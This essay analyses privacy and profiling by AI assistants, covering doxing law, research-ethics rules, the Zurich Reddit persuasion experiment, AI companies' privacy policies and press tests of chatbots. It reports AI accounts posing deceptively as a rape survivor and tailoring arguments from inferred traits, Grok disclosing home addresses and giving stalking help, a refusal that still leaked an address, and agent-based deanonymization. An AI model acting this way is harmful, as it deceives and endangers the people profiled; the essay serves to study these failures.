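The brokers have a serious free-speech argument. An address is true information that the broker often obtained lawfully, and the government generally may not punish people for repeating true information because of its subject. When a law restricts speech by its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive this test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025) reports that the federal trial judge in West Virginia applied it in August 2025.

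Foretek (2026) reports in *W.Va.'s Privacy Law Flouts 1st Amendment, 4th Circ. Told* that news organisations and free-speech groups backed the brokers in the West Virginia appeal. News organisations have reasons of their own to worry. A reporter may need a home address to show that an official lives outside the place he serves. In New Jersey, the journalist Charlie Kratovil discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours away. In 2025 the state's highest court held that Daniel's Law could prevent him from publishing the street address but that he remained free to name the town. Readers lost almost nothing, because the story was about the distance. An assistant could likewise confirm for a journalist which town a public official lives in without giving the house number.

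EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025) replies that selling personal data is a commercial activity and that laws restricting it should face a less demanding test. The dispute is partly about *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. Brokers take the decision to mean that restricting the sale of data restricts speech. EPIC reads it more narrowly and argues that Vermont's mistake was to discriminate against the viewpoint of drug companies promoting their products.

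Another reply, which doesn't depend on whether data are speech, is that compiling public facts can have effects that none of them has separately. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1989, when it allowed the FBI to withhold a man's criminal record requested by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that defends journalists. Much of the record was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court reasoned that scattered files that take a long search to find protect a person in a way that a single summary doesn't. Solove makes the same argument about compiling, and it describes F well.

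However, that case was about what the government must hand over, not what it may forbid others to publish. The decision supports the claim that compiling causes a separate harm, but it doesn't establish that a state can ban compiling. A law aimed at compiling would also have to exempt biographers, reporters and the salesperson in E, and each exemption based on subject matter would give a court another reason to apply strict scrutiny. Laws that depend on conduct, such as selling a person's address after they have asked the company to stop, look more likely to survive.

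Free-speech rights can also block laws that require companies to share customers' addresses. In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and orders. The court held that the city was compelling the apps to speak, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026).

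How these rules apply to a model's answers is less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The First Amendment might prevent a state from ordering AI companies to refuse F, but it limits only the government, so it doesn't oblige any company to answer.

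## Where research ethics draws the line

Universities have dealt with similar questions for decades. Research on people usually needs approval from an ethics board, so universities have had to define when analysing someone's data counts as studying that person, and what the researcher then owes them. These rules don't apply to shops or stalkers, but an AI company can learn from them and from the cases in which they failed.

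### Who counts as a human subject

In the United States, the main research ethics regulation is the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017. It covers research that those agencies conduct or support. It protects people mainly through informed consent and review by an institutional review board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

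Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a living person is a human subject if a researcher learns something by intervening in her life or interacting with her, or if the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about her. An intervention can be as small as changing her surroundings for the study, so posting comments to see how she reacts would qualify.

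Information about a person is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where she can reasonably expect nobody to be watching or recording. It is also private if she gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows who she is or could "readily" find out. As in the EU court's ruling on coded comments, whether information is identifiable depends on who holds it.

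The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation that aims at generalizable knowledge. None of the six requests fits that definition, because the shop wants to sell things and the man in F wants to know about one woman. The rule even excludes journalism and biography, because they focus on the particular people they describe. The GDPR, by contrast, relaxes some of its duties for research with suitable safeguards.

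The rule therefore can't classify F. It assumes that the researcher wants to find a pattern and doesn't much care who the subjects are, so it is more useful for A and for the many requests to study a collection of other people's posts.

### Exemptions for public and nameless data

The two most relevant exemptions let a researcher reuse identifiable private information without consent. The first applies if the information is publicly available, even with names attached. The second covers information that isn't public, provided the researcher records it so that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, doesn't contact them and doesn't re-identify them.

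The first exemption may not cover information that a researcher infers. Suppose a researcher collects public forum comments and uses a model to predict which writers are depressed. The study looks exempt because the comments are public, but nobody published the predictions. The word "generates", which was not in the older definition, seems to cover information that a researcher creates. However, the definition of private information describes facts that someone observed or that the subject provided, and a model's prediction is neither. A board could reasonably decide either way. Models can now infer age, occupation and location from ordinary comments, so this uncertainty affects almost any large collection of posts.

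The second exemption depends on how easily a researcher could identify people, which has changed a great deal since 2017. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt whether the definition still protects privacy now that AI makes re-identification easier. The drafters expected such changes and required the agencies to consult experts on re-identification and re-examine the definition within a year, then at least every four years. The agencies must also keep a public list of techniques that make information identifiable. The World Privacy Forum describes a conference where federal staff suggested that they might need new criteria for judging the confidentiality of shared data.

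Some universities already ask for more caution than the exemptions require. *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tells researchers to contact the review office before merging public datasets if that could make people easier to identify. This precaution addresses the risk of combining datasets that might each be exempt on their own.

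### People who never took part

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, proposes judging computer security research by whether it could harm people, including those who never took part. Checking only for human subjects could miss such harm, because these researchers often study machines and networks. For example, someone who runs live malicious software in a laboratory has no subjects in the usual sense, but the software could escape and infect a stranger's computer.

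The Menlo Report builds on the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of research ethics behind the Common Rule. It keeps Belmont's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also fills some of the gaps left by the public-data exemption. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues warn that a board may not treat data as public just because anyone can open them, particularly if they contain fields that identify people. They also write that consent to one study doesn't extend to another, and that one group member's consent doesn't imply consent from the rest. By that standard, Muse's users could not consent for their friends.

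If an ethics board waives consent, it may require the researcher to tell people afterwards that they were studied and to destroy their data if they ask. This gives some control back to people who had no chance to refuse.

The two documents also differ on what to consider after publication. *The Menlo Report* tells researchers to consider how malicious people might use their results, and whether that harm could outweigh the benefit. The Common Rule tells boards to leave the "long-range effects of applying knowledge", such as effects on public policy, out of the risks they weigh. This limit is reasonable because a board could otherwise block a study because its members disliked where the findings might lead. But it also means a board could approve research on a better way to find people after considering only the risks to people in the experiment.

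### Expectations in semi-public places

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has published ethical guidelines since 2002. They are mostly questions for researchers to work through, because the same method can be harmless in one community and damaging in another. The 2012 version recognises that people may post where anyone can read and still expect some privacy. Members of an open miscarriage support group, for example, know that strangers can see their messages, but they are writing to each other. Researchers have to do more to protect people who are more vulnerable.

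This is close to Nissenbaum's theory, and it has practical consequences. If a researcher quotes a post word for word, readers may find its author by pasting the quote into a search engine. Paraphrasing reduces that risk and does little harm to most studies.

AoIR (2019) announced that the third version of its guidelines supplements the earlier two and addresses large datasets and AI. This version also covers every stage of a project and researchers' own safety. When researchers decide case by case, two careful people can reach different answers, and someone in a hurry can choose the convenient one. A university board can tolerate these problems because it reviews a manageable number of proposals. An assistant that answers millions of people needs defaults, though the guidelines' questions could help its designers choose them.

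### Facebook profiles from one college

In September 2008, a team of sociologists running a project called "Tastes, Ties, and Time" released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students, a whole year group at an unnamed American college. The college and Facebook had given permission and a review board had approved the study, but nobody had asked the students. The team removed names, delayed the release of students' favourite books, films and music, and made anyone who wanted the data promise not to identify people.

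Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar, soon worked out that the college was Harvard without using the data itself. The public codebook gave the size of the class and some unusually named degree subjects, and the researchers had made further revealing remarks in public. The codebook also showed that some places of origin had only one student. Picking one person out of 1,700 takes about 10.7 bits of information, and for those students, place of origin alone supplied all of it. In a 2010 article, Zimmer also pointed out that the research assistants who downloaded the profiles belonged to Harvard's own network, so they may have seen pages that students had opened only to people at the college.

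Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the team were sociologists rather than technologists. He asked what a hacker could do with the data that couldn't be done just as easily on Facebook. That defence fails if some pages were visible only within Harvard. He also overlooked that one file is much easier to search than 1,700 separate pages. The team took the data offline, saying it needed to do more to protect the students.

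### Dating profiles from OkCupid

In May 2016, two Danish researchers, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on almost 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had used software to collect usernames, ages, locations and answers to thousands of questions, some about sex and drugs. They left out photographs because those would have taken up too much disk space. They did not ask the users or the company for permission, and they did not try to anonymise the data.

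When someone on Twitter asked whether he had anonymised the data, Kirkegaard replied that it was "already public". The paper made the same defence and presented the release as a more useful form of the same data. The problem was that this form also made individual members easier to look up. A member who answered a question about her sex life expected possible dates to read her answer, one profile at a time. With the file, a colleague who knew a username she also used elsewhere could find her answers in seconds, without joining the site or knowing that she had ever used it.

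The Open Science Framework, the website that hosted the file, removed it after OkCupid made a copyright complaint. Aarhus University, where Kirkegaard was a student, said he had acted on his own. No board appears to have reviewed the project beforehand, so the case offers little evidence about how well review works. It does show that people can use the public-data argument, which is also the basis of an exemption in the Common Rule, to defend using almost anything they can see after logging in.

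### Arguments tailored to Reddit users

The most recent dispute involved both inference and deception. For four months, University of Zurich researchers ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and other users didn't notice they were talking to software.

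404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed at times as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second language model first used the posting history of the person who had started the discussion to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The first model then used these guesses to tailor its argument. These personalised comments had the highest success rate, 18%.

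Shops also infer traits and then choose a message, but shoppers know that the shop is trying to sell them something. These users thought that another person was sharing an experience. They would have counted as human subjects under the Common Rule because the researchers interacted with them, whatever a review board thought about the inferences. The rule exempts brief, harmless experiments on behaviour, but the exemption covers deception only if participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them.

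The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules. They argued that the importance of studying AI persuasion justified doing so, and that asking for consent would have been impractical. An American review board can waive consent for that reason only if the study also poses minimal risk and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. The university's committee rated the risks as minimal, which is hard to accept for the discussion of sexual violence against men, where a program posted as if it were a survivor.

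The researchers also said they had used only broad demographic traits and a two-step process to protect privacy. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that this doesn't fully match the plan they registered, which called for the model to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. Their instructions also told the model that users had "provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, and this false assurance came from university researchers whose project an ethics committee had reviewed.

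Accounts of that review differ. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the researchers said the committee had approved their approach and that the university stood by its approval. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, which were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers did not follow those recommendations.

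Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. An American board could have required the changes or rejected the study.

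### How deanonymization researchers treated their subjects

When researchers successfully identify an anonymous person in a deanonymization test, they do to her what they are warning about. Lermen and colleagues mostly avoided this by testing people who had already revealed their identities, or by splitting one person's posts in two. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study. The team published no names and withheld the matching code, the processed data and the agent's exact instructions.

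The exception was the test on Anthropic's anonymous interviews with scientists. Lermen and colleagues point out that an earlier study had carried out a similar attack, but this is only a partial defence because that study recovered six identities and theirs recovered nine, so at least three scientists were newly identified. Their ethics statement doesn't mention telling the nine scientists, although the team had identified them and could have contacted them.

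Other teams used less intrusive methods. Chen's team relied on people who had agreed to take part, and Wen and Li used fictional interviews for their main test. Consent works well for testing dossiers, but it is harder to use when testing whether someone who is hiding can be found.

These precautions mainly protect the people in the experiments, but publication could harm others. Lermen and colleagues take this risk seriously, listing stalking among the possible harms and abuse survivors among the people who depend on anonymity. They published because the models were already widely available and they wanted to warn people while an attack still took some skill.

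Withholding the code protects few people if anyone moderately skilled can already do it, and if the code would make a real difference, a detailed description of the method might too. Withholding it can still make sense, because the code would mostly help people with too little skill to rebuild the system, and an impulsive stalker may well be one of them. But the team's simplest test used an ordinary AI agent with web search, so even such a stalker would not have needed much of what they withheld.

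I still think publishing was the right decision. The capability came from general improvements in language models, which would have happened without the paper. By October, other researchers had found that models anyone can download could identify people too. The benefit is less certain than the team suggests, because a warning helps someone about to open an anonymous account more than it helps someone with ten years of old posts. The team also doubts that AI companies can block the method, which leaves platforms to limit bulk access to their users' posts.

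### What an assistant could borrow

The easiest practice to copy is data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the task needs. For request A, an assistant can work from purchases and customer codes, and can suggest that the shop delete names and street addresses before uploading the file. For request E, it can use only information about the contact's work. An agent can also delete its notes when it finishes, as *The Menlo Report* recommends for research records that could identify people.

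Reporting on groups is nearly as easy. Suppose a student uploads 5,000 posts from a forum for new parents and asks how often they mention loneliness. She needs a count for each month and perhaps some paraphrased examples, but not a list of the loneliest users. If she then asks for that list, she has changed the project. A researcher has to report such a change to the board before making it, and an AI agent could likewise stop and reconsider when a task moves from a forum's topics to its members.

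An assistant can also ask whether the people concerned would object. Asking this would have exposed the problem in all three disputes; a dating site's members, for example, would probably object to a searchable file. An objection can't be decisive, because a corrupt minister will object to any investigation. *The Menlo Report* suggests weighing the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, not the benefit to the researcher. F fails that test. A survivor's search for her abuser would also fail, because the benefit is mostly her own safety, so this research standard is too strict for people with urgent personal reasons.

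Independent review is harder to transfer to an AI assistant. An American review board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and members may not review projects where they have a conflicting interest. No company can convene five people for every message. It could, however, ask outsiders to review its general rules and a sample of the assistant's answers and refusals. This would help because the company's own staff have a commercial interest in how often the assistant complies with requests.

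### What a board knows and an assistant doesn't

A board's judgement depends on information that an assistant rarely has.

| | Review board | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A named researcher with an employer | An account, and whatever the user types |
| Plan | A written protocol, with later changes | The current message and perhaps earlier ones |
| Data | How the researcher will store and protect them | Usually nothing |
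| Afterwards | Yearly checks on riskier studies | Usually nothing |

A researcher who lies to an ethics board can lose her funding or her job, but a man who falsely tells an assistant that he is studying "the daily routines of women in Leeds" faces no such penalty, and he can easily make up an approval number. Even a request from a real institution can be untruthful, as the Zurich researchers' instruction about consent shows. An assistant should therefore give little weight to an unsupported claim of ethics approval and much more to whether the output would identify anyone. It can help the student with her monthly counts whether or not it believes what she says about her university.

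Some legitimate studies need information about specific people, such as a project that traces former patients to see how they are doing. For these, an AI company could offer a verified account like the one that would suit process servers, and attach the research plan that the ethics board approved. The assistant could then compare each request with the plan. This would be slow and would mostly help people at established institutions, but they are the ones who already have an approved plan.

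## The rules AI companies have written

AI companies have to write their rules before they know who will ask for what, whereas an ethics board judges one project at a time. Companies publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product, and the company enforces them by warning users or closing accounts. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the model should respond. This difference matters most for rules about intent, because a company investigating an account can read months of messages, while the model may have only one.

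### Anthropic's rules on dossiers and tracking

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, covers everyone who uses Claude, including companies that build products on it. Users may not compile dossiers, or work out who is behind an anonymous account, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Because the rule depends on purpose, the salesperson in E can ask for a page about a business contact, but a man who wants to frighten the same woman can't, even though the two pages might be identical.

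The rule on tracking bars users from monitoring a person's location, movements, online activities or associations without her consent, and it also covers analysing data that somebody has already collected. A man who pastes in two years of a woman's posts and asks when she is usually alone would break this rule whatever his motive. The tracking rule is therefore more useful against F than the rule on dossiers, because his question shows what he is doing even if he gives no reason.

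Anthropic prohibits users from combining data from several sources into profiles for sale without the subjects' knowledge and consent, but only if the profiles further some other use that its policy prohibits. A broker who sells to anyone without asking why they want a profile could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Docusearch also knew little about its client when it sold Amy Boyer's workplace address, and the New Hampshire court treated that ignorance as a reason for more care.

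One section of the policy also uses "aggregate" in two opposite senses. The ban on dossiers applies to users who "aggregate personal information on individuals", where the word means compiling details about a person. The exceptions permit "aggregated or anonymized analysis", where it means pooling data from many people. Most readers could work out the difference from context, but Anthropic doesn't define "aggregated" or "anonymized" or set a minimum group size. It is unclear, for example, whether a file of 40,000 customers without their names counts as anonymized.

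Other exceptions cover journalism, content moderation and analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on their own bank accounts. There is no exception for personal safety. A survivor who asks once which town her abuser lives in probably doesn't break the rule on dossiers, since she means him no harm. If she asks every month, she is arguably monitoring his location without his consent, which the policy prohibits.

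Anthropic lets some vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. It could offer process servers something similar, although the policy doesn't mention such a programme. Under the policy, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions for some government customers, so the limits on surveillance may differ between customers.

### Different wording for agents

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what customers may not do with agents. These include monitoring people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent", and building profiles of people based on their protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Neither prohibition mentions a harmful purpose.

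The wording on monitoring is too weak because, read literally, it allows an agent to monitor someone who has been notified but hasn't agreed. A man who tells his former girlfriend that he will be watching everything she posts has notified her, and the message may well be part of the stalking. The main policy closes this gap by requiring consent.

The wording on profiles, by contrast, may be too strict. "Personal circumstances" could include almost anything about a person's life, such as a business contact's recent return from parental leave. The salesperson's agent might break this rule by adding that to its summary, even if the contact had announced it on her professional page.

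Anthropic presents these examples as illustrations of the main policy, so the two texts ought to agree. The guidance appears to be the older of the two, which may explain the mismatch. The dossier experiment still gives a good reason for stricter limits on agents, because each step looked routine when the model carried it out, and the purpose was clear only from the finished dossier. But a customer who reads both texts can't easily tell which limit applies.

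### What OpenAI treats as private

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) relies mainly on the kind of information requested, which is not one of the four features. If a user asks for someone's private or sensitive details, the assistant must decline, even when anyone could find them online. This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers building on the model can switch it off. For public figures, the assistant can share facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

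OpenAI explains the rule with examples of right and wrong answers. When a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the assistant should give her office's contact details rather than refuse. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the assistant should decline. It can invite the user to explain why they want to reach her, but only to suggest an official route.

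In another example, a user wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas. The assistant should provide names and contact details, even though many of the agents are private individuals. OpenAI doesn't say why, but contextual integrity would explain it. An estate agent publishes her number so that strangers will call about houses, whereas the mayor gives her personal number to people she knows. A filter that checked only for named people's phone numbers would treat the two alike.

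In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme and asks for every employee's email address, home address, phone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The assistant should withhold the private details and help with the partnership. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as wrong, along with an answer in which the assistant starts collecting the details itself. The user's purpose is harmless, but it doesn't entitle them to the employees' home addresses.

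All these examples concern facts that somebody could look up one at a time, rather than a weekly routine inferred from dozens of harmless posts, which is much of what the man in F wants. The rule probably covers such inferences, because OpenAI says that whether information is private depends partly on context, but an example would have made this clearer.

### Files that the user supplies

The privacy rule has an exception for material the user provides. In OpenAI's example, someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of each person's name, class year and phone number. The assistant should produce it, although it would decline to find many of those numbers itself. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the file, so reformatting it adds very little risk, and that ordinary software could do the same job. The assistant should also assume the user has the right to share the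 file.

Customer analytics needs this exception because nearly every shop's file contains personal data. Without it, an assistant that followed the rule strictly could not sort a mailing list. The reasoning is also convincing for the directory, because a phone number is as easy to read in the original as in the spreadsheet.

The reasoning is much less convincing for a collection of one woman's posts. A man who has saved two years of them may not know which evenings she spends alone, and a timetable would tell him. Solove's argument about compiling applies even if every fact in the timetable came from the man's own file. OpenAI limits the exception by telling the assistant to use only material from the user's input and not to infer missing parts of disallowed content. That should exclude the timetable, but the exception also permits summarising and classifying, and it is hard to separate a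 summary of someone's posts from an inference about her. A better test would be whether the answer reveals something about a person that the user couldn't readily see in the file.

### Assuming good intentions

OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that the user means well when a request is ambiguous, and to help unless another rule forbids an answer. The assistant must never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the user reveals an illicit aim, it should refuse, even if it would give the same information in another context.

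OpenAI illustrates this with a question about the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should do the calculation without asking whether the user intends to build the bomb, since mentioning a bomb doesn't suggest that he does. If he adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to fill it, the assistant should refuse.

Under OpenAI's rules, a user's purpose can be grounds for refusing a request for personal information, but it can't justify answering a request that would otherwise be refused. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for private information that the user didn't supply, so a process server with a real case number gets the same answer as a man who has invented one. Asking for reasons would therefore achieve nothing when the information is private. The rule also denies the information to people with good reasons, such as a survivor who needs to know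 whether her abuser has moved nearby.

OpenAI gives a similar reason for one of its rules on political persuasion, which prohibit tailoring manipulative messages to particular people or demographic groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters describes himself and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should give him general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The same problem arises when a man pastes in a woman's posts and claims to be her. The rules also prohibit targeting a segment of several million young voters this way, so targeting isn't always acceptable just because the group is large.

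### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

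OpenAI's approach to privacy seems to have carried over into the new version of its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found that the "red line" principles were unchanged and the order of authority was essentially the same. Privacy is now more prominent in the description of root-level rules. In 2025, OpenAI described these rules mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking, and to protect the order of authority. The new description emphasises preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz dislikes this shift but considers the two versions similar in practice, so the examples from 2025 are probably still a fair guide.

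The most relevant addition is a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and connected files. Under this section, models should respect "contextual integrity", the name of Nissenbaum's theory. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example in which a user tells the model she is pregnant and later asks for help with a message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. More generally, the model shouldn't use a remembered fact merely because it is available, and it should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred.

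In that example the subject is also the user, who can complain if the model gets it wrong. The principle should protect other people too. If a man's friend emailed him that she was pregnant, his assistant would have even less reason to mention it to his colleagues. Cornelißen advises companies to keep other people's personal data out of the model's memory altogether. That is sensible for a team that writes status reports, but it would make a personal agent much less useful.

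### Other policies, and the features they use

OpenAI also has usage policies for its customers. The October 2025 version prohibits compiling, monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. It separately prohibits classifying individuals by their behaviour or traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent. Google may allow exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the benefit to the public is much greater than the harm. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tells users in its 2025 policy not to violate anyone's privacy but doesn't explain what that means.

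Meta's 2025 policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models prohibits users from collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about people, including their health, unless the law gives them the right to do so. The rule clearly applies to a shop that wants to predict pregnancies, but Meta can't see what someone does with a model on their own computer.

The table shows which features each text relies on. A dash means that the text has no general rule of that kind on profiling.

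| Text | Pooling | Identifiability | Consent | Purpose | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | Permits aggregated analysis | Permits anonymized analysis | Needed for tracking | Decides whether a dossier is acceptable | Extra limits on health data and non-public contact details |
| Anthropic, agent guidance | – | – | Consent or notice needed for monitoring | – | No profiles based on sensitive traits |
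| OpenAI, Model Spec of 2025 | – | – | – | A stated illicit aim leads to refusal | Main test |
| OpenAI, usage policies | – | – | Needed for compiling private information | – | No inference of sensitive traits |
| Google | – | – | Needed for tracking | Possible exceptions for public benefit | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | – | – | One possible source of a legal right | – | Limits on private and sensitive facts |

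Only Anthropic explicitly exempts aggregate results, perhaps because the other companies thought it obvious that averages are harmless. Most of the rules mention consent, although a model usually can't check whether anyone gave it.

These usage policies restrict customers rather than the companies' own products. Meta's Muse keeps pages on its users' friends, and the Llama policy does not prevent that. A friend who objects has to rely on the law or on Meta's other commitments.

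### Applying the rules to three requests

Request C is to identify which customers are pregnant. Anthropic's policy prohibits collecting or misusing health data without permission, but it is unclear whether inferring a pregnancy from purchases of lotion and supplements counts as collecting. The policy also prohibits breaking the law, and European law is much stricter about such predictions than California law.

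If every customer has explicitly agreed to the analysis, perhaps by joining a club for expectant parents, Anthropic's usage policy seems to allow it. OpenAI's usage policies seem to forbid it even then, because their ban on inferring sensitive attributes has no exception for consent. Allowing it is better, because the women know about the prediction and presumably want the offers. The ban is also too broad for ordinary marketing. It covers classifying individuals by their behaviour, as a shop does when it scores accounts in B, and OpenAI probably doesn't mean to forbid that.

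In practice, Request D, the list of one segment's customers in one building, gets the same answer under both companies' rules. OpenAI treats filtering a file that the user uploaded like reformatting the alumni directory, so the assistant should comply without asking why, whether the user is planning a delivery route or is curious about the neighbours. Anthropic's policy distinguishes between these purposes, at least in Europe, where the curious employee would be breaking privacy law. But Claude receives the same file and the same words from both users, so it would probably produce the list for either. The shop is better placed to prevent such misuse, by limiting which employees can open customer records.

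In E, both companies allow a summary of the contact's job, employer and published work. They differ if the salesperson also wants the contact's personal mobile number, which appears on an old web page. OpenAI would have the assistant decline, because a private number stays private even when it is online. Anthropic restricts "non-public contact details", and a number on an open page is arguably public. OpenAI's answer is preferable, because the salesperson loses almost nothing by calling the contact's office instead.

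OpenAI's approach works less well for investigative reporting. A journalist may want to find out who runs a network of anonymous accounts that threatens election officials. Anthropic allows this as journalism, provided the journalist doesn't intend to harass anyone. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should refuse if that person's identity counts as private, however strong the public interest. But Anthropic's exception can be abused, because anyone can claim to be a journalist.

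### Firm rules or case-by-case judgment

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies much more on judgment than the Model Spec does. It asks Claude to weigh many values, including privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, and access to information. None of its few absolute prohibitions concerns stalking. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response across all of them, which here means weighing the stalkers stopped against the harmless people turned away. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

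OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for more detailed rules. A model has access only to the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation, his intentions or what he will do with the answer. Intelligence alone can't make up for this missing information or settle which values should take priority when they conflict. Written rules also make answers to similar requests more consistent, and they let the public tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or what the company intended.

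Consistency is especially valuable against stalkers. If a model decides by how believable a story is, a persuasive stalker will get an address that an honest but inarticulate person is refused, and he can keep trying stories until one works. If the rule ignores the story, he gains nothing by lying, which is a strong reason to prefer such a rule when the possible harm is severe.

But OpenAI's rule is less firm than its root-level status suggests, because someone still has to judge whether a fact is private, as the different answers about the mayor and the estate agents show. The rule mostly has the model assess the information instead of the requester's motives. That is an improvement, because the model can't examine the motives.

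A firm rule is therefore most appropriate for a private person's home address and daily routine, where a mistake can be fatal and the requester's explanation is hard to check. Judgment is better for a request like E, where most requesters are harmless and a refusal wastes their time. Judgment is also needed to decide which details belong in the summary, since no list of forbidden facts would cover everything that could embarrass or endanger a business contact.

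Rules about purpose still belong in usage policies, because a company can enforce them later, when it has more evidence, by closing the account. OpenAI takes roughly this approach, treating misuse of an innocent-looking answer as a matter for its usage policies rather than a mistake by the model. This works only if someone reviews the account, and a single polite question about where a woman lives wouldn't prompt a review.

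Better examples would help with either approach. OpenAI says it chooses examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers. The privacy examples from 2025 have a similar problem, since few people would think a business proposal justifies handing over employees' credit card details. A woman asking whether the man named in her protection order has moved to her town would be a more useful example, because OpenAI would have to say what the assistant should tell her.

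## Tests of what AI assistants do when asked to profile someone

An AI model may not follow its company's written rules, so journalists have tested assistants by asking them for people's addresses, and researchers have given AI agents tasks that involve private records. The results vary widely between products. Some models that refuse a request in conversation carry it out when they have tools.

### Asking Grok for ordinary people's addresses

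In December 2025 the technology news site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Some prompts contained only a name and the word "address". According to Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Grok gave current home addresses for ten of them, outdated addresses for seven and correct workplace addresses for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, and it refused outright once.

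Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses, although the journalists hadn't asked for them. A three-word request could be enough to get these details. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

With only 33 names, the true share of current home addresses could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. Even at the top of that range, a stalker who trusted Grok's first answer would often have gone to a previous address or a stranger's home. The journalists gave no reason for wanting the addresses, so the test measured how Grok responds by default, including to a stalker who doesn't reveal their purpose.

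Futurism then tried clearly alarming requests. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok gave detailed help to a user who asked about stalking a former partner, and planned ways to run into an invented classmate. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same prompts. When the user claimed that a world-famous singer was his girlfriend, Grok agreed and reassured him. This fits the argument by McGlynn and colleagues that training on human approval makes models too agreeable.

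In one answer, the assistant declined to help the user meet an athlete at his private home but included information about where he lived. A grader who looked for words of refusal would have marked that answer as safe.

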